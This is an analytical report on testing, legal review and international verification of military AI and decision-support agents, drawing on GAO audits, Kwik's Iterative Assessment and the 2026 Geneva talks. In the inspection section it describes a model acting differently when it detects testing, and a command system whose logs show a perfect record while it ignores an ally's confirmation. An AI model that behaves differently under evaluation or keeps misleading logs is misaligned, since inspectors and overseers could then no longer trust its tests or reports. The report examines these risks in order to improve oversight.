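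China has published much less about its internal procedures, so its approvals can't be compared with those of other countries. In a 2022 working paper for diplomatic talks in Geneva, however, it listed five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons. One is that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect, and another is that nobody can stop it once it has started. Few real systems would have all five features, and the paper doesn't explain how a ministry would establish that a weapon's abilities had expanded too far.

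### How many people check

Rules for retesting achieve little without staff to carry them out. The Pentagon's main independent check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing and wrote Manual 5000.101. In May 2025, five months after the manual took effect, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal departments for Congress, audited the effects of the cuts.

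In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal, ready and efficient. He gave a broader rationale in a speech that November: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the department would accept more faults in new equipment so that troops wouldn't have to fight with old equipment.

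The office had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. It now has roughly four programmes per position, up from two, without counting the lost contractors. Defense News reports that some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. The office's staff told GAO that they now covered more weapons, often outside their fields. They also warned that the services could use fast-track purchasing to avoid tests that the law requires. The office oversaw 15 of about 110 active projects on one such route.

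GAO found a risk that faulty weapons could reach troops, but no confirmed case. A case would be hard to confirm soon, because weapons that aren't tested leave no record of failed tests. The cuts abolished the directorate that dealt with policy and emerging technologies, which would presumably have had a large part in extending the manual to generative AI, including language-model agents.

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), covered the Pentagon's responsible AI programme. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides the policy and guidance, and the services carry them out. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include building trust through testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Officials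 told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, but the division's three officials write guidance and don't approve or test each system. The staff shortage is therefore more likely to mean that guidance arrives late or never. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials in four parts of the department had problems during that gap that they could have used the council's help with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing.

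GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three didn't know whether they would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks. GAO says the ten can't represent all 378 projects, but the three uncertain answers matter because monitoring is the part of the American rules that is supposed to catch changes after approval.

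The AI office's place in the hierarchy is also in dispute. In August 2025 the department made it report to the research chief instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* notes that some analysts saw new bureaucratic barriers and a loss of focus on AI. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move let it work much faster. Both could be true, since Mapes was describing the delivery of AI, not its oversight.

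### Approvals that expire

The simplest way to ensure that someone makes the third decision is to let approvals expire. The Pentagon already does this in computer security, where permission to operate a system normally expires within three years. If an agent's approval expired each year, the navy would eventually have to review the August agent, even if no alarm had sounded and no one had declared a change.

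Expiry is a slow safeguard on its own. With yearly renewals, a harmful change that escaped all other checks would last six months on average before a renewal could reveal it. Renewal can also become a formality, particularly if the alternative is to switch off a system that a headquarters depends on. If each renewal took two people one month, renewing all 378 systems every year would occupy 63 people, more than the whole operational test office has positions for. If 40 of the systems recommended targets or moved forces, renewing only those would take about seven people.

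Retesting when behaviour changes would catch many problems sooner, and engineers already have the replays and drift measures to do it. But under Manual 5000.101 the programme manager writes the criteria that trigger new tests, and a manager whose career depends on delivering updates has reason to set the threshold high. The operational test office reviews the plans of programmes on its oversight list, so a programme that leaves the list loses that outside review. An independent tester would be a better choice to set the threshold, with expiring approvals as a backstop for changes that no measure was designed to detect.

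### Changes agreed in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem with devices that learn. Since 2022, American law has let a manufacturer file a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could cause. Once the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

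This would suit the task group's sonar classifier well. The navy could agree beforehand that engineers may retrain it each quarter on new recordings without a senior review, provided that the list of ship types stays the same and the new version correctly labels all 300 minelayer recordings held back for testing. If the new version fails this test, the old one stays in use.

Even here the plan needs a limit on attempts. A version that misses 1 percent of minelayers has about a 5 percent chance of passing such a test by luck ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). If engineers submit twelve versions like that in a year and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is

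$$1-(1-0.049)^{12} \approx 0.45$$

or nearly even. If the test cases never change, the engineers may also learn from their failures what the cases contain. The manual's secret and growing test set is a good remedy for the second problem, and a cap on submissions or a longer test would deal with the first.

The method transfers poorly to an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model. A change plan has to describe the change in advance, and nobody can list how next month's language model will differ from this month's. A plan could instead specify tests and accept any model that passes them, but it would be only as good as those tests, and the tests for planning and ranking targets are weak. Unlike hospitals, militaries also face opponents, who could study a published change plan to find out what the manufacturer has stopped checking.

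A ministry might sensibly allow retrained classifiers, new map data and corrected rules under a plan, but require new approval for new models, new tools and new authority to act. Memory would be hard to place in either group. The plan could let the agent store observations but not procedures, or set a maximum age for anything it remembers.

### Owners and contracts

Testing always leaves some risk, and several people usually share the decision to accept it. Making one named person responsible would leave a clearer record. In the earlier example of an agent that mislabelled 12 of 400 contacts, the fleet commander who fielded it anyway would sign a statement that about 3 percent of labels were wrong in tests, that the threat from mines justified the risk, and that the decision would be reviewed on a set date. Later officers could then see what the commander had known, and could not mistake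 the signature for proof that the agent had passed its tests.

In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents did better with one agent in charge of safety, which offers some indirect support. A human owner needs similar powers, above all the power to switch the system off. Naming an owner helps little if that person moves to another post after two years, can't see the logs or depends on a supplier for every fact about the model. Risk also accumulates when ownership is divided. The navy may own the agent, an ally the reporting network and a company the model, and each could accept a small risk without anyone accepting the combined risk.

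Some of these problems are easiest to solve in the contract. Under Manual 5000.101, test organisations are to seek contract terms that give them access to training data, model structure and trained parameters, but suppliers of commercial models guard this information. According to Bot Mutiny, one Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics.

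A ministry that can't get the model's parameters can still ask for terms that make retesting possible. The contract could require the supplier to announce every change to the model, keep the tested version available for, say, six months, and let the ministry run a frozen copy for comparison. These terms require little from the supplier beyond computing and some flexibility. Eight companies are cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, so it should have the bargaining power to get them. Knowing which terms have worked before would help. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to later ones, which suggests that they haven't done so consistently.

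### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's argument that delay is also dangerous deserves a better answer than a general appeal to caution. A system that sits on a test range protects nobody. If it would prevent $s$ deaths a month and testing takes $m$ months, the delay costs $sm$ lives. Against this, suppose the system has a probability $q$ of a serious fault that would kill $h$ people a month for $L$ months before anyone found and fixed it, and that testing would catch the fault with probability $c$. Testing first saves lives on average if

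$$q\,c\,h\,L > s\,m$$

If a wartime air-defence update would save ten lives a month and needs two months of testing, 20 people will die because of the wait. If the update also has a one-in-ten chance of a fault that would kill 30 people a month for six months, and tests catch four faults in five, testing saves about 14 lives on average. On these invented numbers, the ministry should field the update at once.

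The result is sensitive to $L$. If the fault would go unnoticed for a year, testing saves about 29 lives and the ministry should wait. Good monitoring after fielding therefore makes early fielding defensible, and a ministry that wants to move faster should spend more on it. The Pentagon has cut its independent test office while shortening its deadlines. By this reasoning that is a mistake, unless the services have built up their own monitoring without describing it publicly. The cuts may not even save time, because an office with about a third of its former positions has to take longer over each test, run fewer tests or test less thoroughly.

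The argument for speed is also much weaker in peacetime, when $s$ is close to zero and the main cost of testing is money. A ministry can then delay fielding a system until it has been tested, although it can't always tell how long the peace will last. During a war, a ministry can field a new agent in stages. The agent could draw up plans for officers to compare with their own while testing continues, and gain authority as the evidence accumulates.

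Directive 3000.09 already allows the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The rules on testing and monitoring are in a separate section and remain in force. The directive sets no end date for a waiver. If waivers expired after 90 days, a commander could still have the weapon in time for battle, and the officials who skipped the review would have to hold it afterwards.

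## Legal review and checks between states

The law of war requires a state to check whether it can use its own weapons lawfully, and officials can't waive this requirement as they can their own ministry's reviews. If the state has made an agreement with other states about military AI, it will also want to check whether they are keeping it. A navy that reviews its own maritime agent can read the code, replay the logs and question the officers, but it has little reason to find fault with an agent it wants to use. A neighbouring state has plenty of reason to look for faults, but it can see only where the navy's frigates go.

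### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at combatants and away from civilians. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute, reports growing agreement that customary law, which binds all states, contains at least a basic version of the duty. However, few states seem to carry out such reviews, and few explain how they do it. The protocol doesn't require them to disclose the results.

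Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review covers decision-support systems. Those against can argue that the software injures nobody and that the law already governs the officer who acts on its advice. They can also object that a state reviewing every planning tool would have to include spreadsheets. Those in favor can argue that "method" presumably means something other than "weapon", and that a headquarters that takes its targets from a machine's ranked list is fighting in a different way from one that doesn't. Kwik assumes that reviews should cover decision support and doesn't try to settle the question. The argument for review seems strong for software that proposes targets and weak for software that plans fuel deliveries. The maritime agent is somewhere in between, since the label "minelayer" could lead to an attack.

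### When a system that learns becomes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon. On the narrowest reading, a state reviews the weapon once, just before adopting it. Many states review at several stages of development, and some have rules for reviewing a weapon again. Kwik quotes the triggers that Australia, Britain and Belgium use. Applied literally to the task group's software, they give quite different results:

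| What triggers a review | Engineers retrain the classifier | The agent's memory grows | An old fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption only | No | No | No |
| Adaptation or modification (Australia) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Any change in use or capability (Britain) | If capability changes | If capability changes | No |
| Relevant new information (Belgium) | If tests reveal something new | If monitoring reveals something new | Yes |

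Some commentators worry that if a system keeps learning, its legal review becomes "invalid immediately upon the use of the system". Kwik thinks this concern is often overstated, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves. That argument is reasonable for a small nightly adjustment, but it is less reassuring over a year, when many small adjustments could add up to a large change.

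Kwik considers the last column of the table the most important and illustrates it with two invented cases. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians over a month because the software misidentifies people when it views a pattern on their traditional local clothing from a particular angle. Testers had tried typical regional clothing, but not from that angle. In the second, officers under pressure write urgent-sounding requests to a language model that helps them analyse targets. The urgent wording leads the model to prioritise speed over accuracy, and many of the targets the officers approve turn out to be civilians.

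People had learned something about each system since its review, though neither the systems nor their surroundings had changed. The Belgian rule would therefore require a second review in both cases, while a rule that applies only when a system is modified would not.

### Iterative Assessment

Kwik proposes a framework called Iterative Assessment for such cases. It assumes that nobody can foresee every failure of a learning system in war, so a commander who took all feasible precautions did not act unreasonably the first time. It also holds that once an army could know about a fault, it should take all feasible steps to prevent the same harm again. By this standard, a strike that relied on an outdated map would probably not count as an unavoidable accident, because someone could have checked the map.

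The upper tier, Iterative Review, is for the ministry's lawyers and testers. They treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after the system enters service, and revise the approval as soon as the data warrant it. They might ban the drones from regions where people wear that kind of clothing. They might also withdraw approval of the targeting model altogether, since a model that detects urgency may also respond to anger or desperation. Kwik expects such decisions to take longer than the month in which the deaths occurred.

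The lower tier, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, is therefore for commanders. They track harm to civilians, share reports with other units and their superiors, and act on what they learn. In the drone case, Kwik would accept a commander grounding the drones, flying them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or using them only for defence where no civilians are present. Kwik would not accept a commander flying them whenever nobody in view is wearing distinctive clothing, because the reports show only that the victims were local people, and the role of the clothing is still a guess.

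Platoons can detect a fault much sooner if they share reports. Suppose a platoon normally has 0.2 misidentifications a month and the fault raises this to one. A platoon that sees one incident has learned very little, because at least one would occur in about 18 percent of ordinary months. If 20 platoons pool their reports, they would expect about one incident in an ordinary week and about five in a week with the fault. If incidents are independent, five or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 270. The platoons could therefore detect the fault in the first week, whereas a platoon relying on its own reports might still dismiss it as bad luck at the end of the month.

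Kwik presents the framework as good practice, not existing law. A duty to keep reviewing is hard to derive from an article that covers only the stages up to adoption. Part of the lower tier is already legally required, though, because commanders must take precautions against foreseeable harm to civilians. Commanders who have the reports would find it difficult to defend carrying on as before.

Kwik notes that a decision maker who didn't know of a risk lacks the guilty mind that criminal liability requires, even if the risk was technically knowable. This gives commanders an incentive not to collect reports, because one who never collects them is safer from prosecution than one who collects them and misjudges them. The framework avoids this problem in theory by assuming good faith. In practice, an army would have to make reporting compulsory, and Kwik cites research finding that American assessments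 after strikes are often incomplete and focus on whether the target was destroyed.

Frequent updates also limit what an army can learn this way. If the supplier replaces the model every month, many of the lessons will be about a version no longer in use. An enemy may also learn about the restrictions and exploit them, for instance by dressing its fighters in the clothing that keeps the drones away.

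### The 2023 declaration on military AI

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, states that endorsing states should test military AI throughout its life. For systems that learn or update continuously, they should also ensure, through processes such as monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The US directive on autonomous weapons applies nearly the same standard to modified weapons. The declaration also covers command systems because its scope includes decision-support systems, according to Defense and Munitions.

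Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by November 2023. China and Russia were not among them. Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes the text as non-binding guidelines. The declaration leaves each state to decide what counts as a critical safety feature, how much degradation is too much and who monitors it, and it gives no state the right to see another's results. For the maritime agent, a navy could choose the rate of missed minelayers as its critical feature. It could instead choose the off switch, and then truthfully report that the switch still works even if the agent is missing more minelayers.

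### Why inspectors could check missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the longer-range SS-25. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe how inspectors told the two apart. The missiles looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through a missile's casing, so inspectors could identify the SS-20 by measuring the neutrons, without opening the missile.

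This worked because the treaty banned an object and the detector measured a property of that object. Both sides could agree on the reading, and the number of warheads on a missile didn't depend on who was watching. An AI model's behaviour isn't fixed in this way. Two identical copies can act differently if they have different instructions, memories or tools, and a model that recommends restraint in 300 test crises may recommend a strike in the next. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that there is no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of networks in terms people understand, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for experts on all sides to accept.

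American and Soviet nuclear treaties mostly verified the destruction of missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because inspecting a warhead closely could reveal its design, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). Counting missiles was a good substitute because a warhead is much less useful without something to carry it. An agreement on military AI would need something just as easy to count that a dangerous system can't work without.

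### Monitoring computing power

Computing power is the leading candidate for checks between states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a registry of AI chips to nuclear inspectors' accounts of fissile material, and control over the chip supply to limits on uranium enrichment. Researchers are also working on ways to find out what known chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current a chip draws, including some in which training was hidden within other declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of computers. This provides raw evidence of how those computers are used, but doesn't address undeclared ones.

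*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Six would use satellites to find undeclared computers, and five would monitor power consumption for the same purpose. The comparison does not show whether these measures would still work as violations require less computing power and more actors become able to commit them.

A rough calculation shows that this question is important for command systems. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (pieces of words) takes about $6ND$ operations, and running it takes about $2N$ operations per token. This example assumes that $N$ is 100 billion, $D$ is 10 trillion, and a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second.

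| Task | Operations | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | $6\times10^{24}$ | 10,000 chips for 17 days |
| Retrain it on 100 million tokens of military reports | $6\times10^{19}$ | 8 chips for about 5 hours |
| Produce 600 recommendations an hour at 10,000 tokens each | $1.2\times10^{18}$ an hour | About 1 chip |

A satellite might spot the building where the first of these tasks takes place, but the equipment for the other two would fit in a cupboard. Armed forces also use versions of commercial models, whose training is legal and not secret. Monitoring could therefore limit who develops the largest models, but it would reveal almost nothing about how a headquarters uses them.

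Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may be more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally. They present this as a hypothesis and call for research to test it. There is reason to doubt it for command systems, because much of the danger comes from an agent's authority and connections, and giving an agent permission to send orders to a frigate, for example, takes no extra computing.

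### Inspecting models and logs

States could instead let each other's inspectors examine the systems themselves. Fujimoto and Benz propose that states first agree on which parts to share, such as the weights, code, training data and logs, and on how to protect the rest. Inspectors might, for example, test a rival's model on an agreed set of simulated crises in a sealed room and take away only the scores. They could also record a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights, to check later whether a headquarters is still using the same model.

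A matching fingerprint would show that the weights are the same, but not that the instructions, memory and tools are. Monthly updates would soon make the fingerprint out of date. Tests in the sealed room show inspectors only a sample of the model's behaviour, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Access to the weights would help an enemy design attacks, so the host has a legitimate reason to refuse it.

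Logs have a different weakness because the host's own software writes them. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system that displays perfect records of its exchanges with an ally but does not use the ally's confirmation in its actual reasoning.

Surprise visits are also less effective against software. Suppose a state has 40 headquarters and four of them secretly run a forbidden version. Inspectors who visit ten at random have a 70 percent chance of reaching at least one of the four. That would be a strong deterrent against hiding missiles, which are hard to move in the hour between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival, but a technician can replace a model in minutes.

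Inspectors could more easily check compliance with some rules about the equipment around a model. Two states could agree that no cable connects a planning agent to a launcher and that two people must turn keys before it fires. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each state may do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in September 1983 that a report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. By checking keys and cables, inspectors can confirm that such a person is there, but not that the person would have the time or confidence to disagree.

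An agreement can be worth having even if nobody can verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has gone decades without an inspection regime, partly because most of the research also has peaceful uses. States have less reason to cheat on a rule that also protects them, such as one meant to stop an AI agent from starting a war by mistake. Rules against accidents therefore need less verification than rules that require a state to give up an advantage.

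### The talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. A week-long conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement that an expert group will draft a text by 2028. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) sets out the proposals and the result:

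| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | A text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

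The group's report is to recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording of the group's mandate was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still gave the group a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the final wording is consistent with this account. The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which was only to collect elements for a text.

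On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. States could agree on a treaty faster outside the consensus system, but it would bind only those that joined.

The talks hardly touch command systems. According to a United Nations transcript, the conference endorsed a description of autonomous weapons that the expert group had adopted by consensus on 4 September. It covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. 日本時事新聞 reports that the description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide on the specific target and the timing. Maven therefore falls outside it as long as an officer picks each target from the list.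 The description doesn't appear to set a minimum time for that decision, so this would hold even if the officer spent only six seconds on each target.

The group's text includes measures against automation bias and biased data, limits on where and how long a weapon operates, and a requirement that people stay responsible. These could be useful models for decision support, but they apply to autonomous weapons, and even there their force is disputed. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey calls the text a technical reference and says that its mentions of control and human judgement create no new legal standards. The Red Cross wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban had broad support but was left out of the final text. It would have made the question of how much testing is enough a legal one.

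In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not cover other command decisions. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards, according to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Taken literally, this would cover target lists and perhaps the labels on a naval map. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and "involved" could describe an officer who approves everything the system proposes.

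Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a definition that would bring many command systems under closer oversight. It would apply to any military system that depends on machine learning, carries its risks, and helps to decide or advise on the use of lethal force, with or without human supervision. Software that ranks targets would qualify, and the maritime agent might if its labels guided attacks. This definition fits the danger better than one based on who picks the target. It would also cover much of the software that the major powers are now installing in their headquarters. Two of those powers, the United States and Russia, voted in October against negotiating rules even for a narrower class of weapons.
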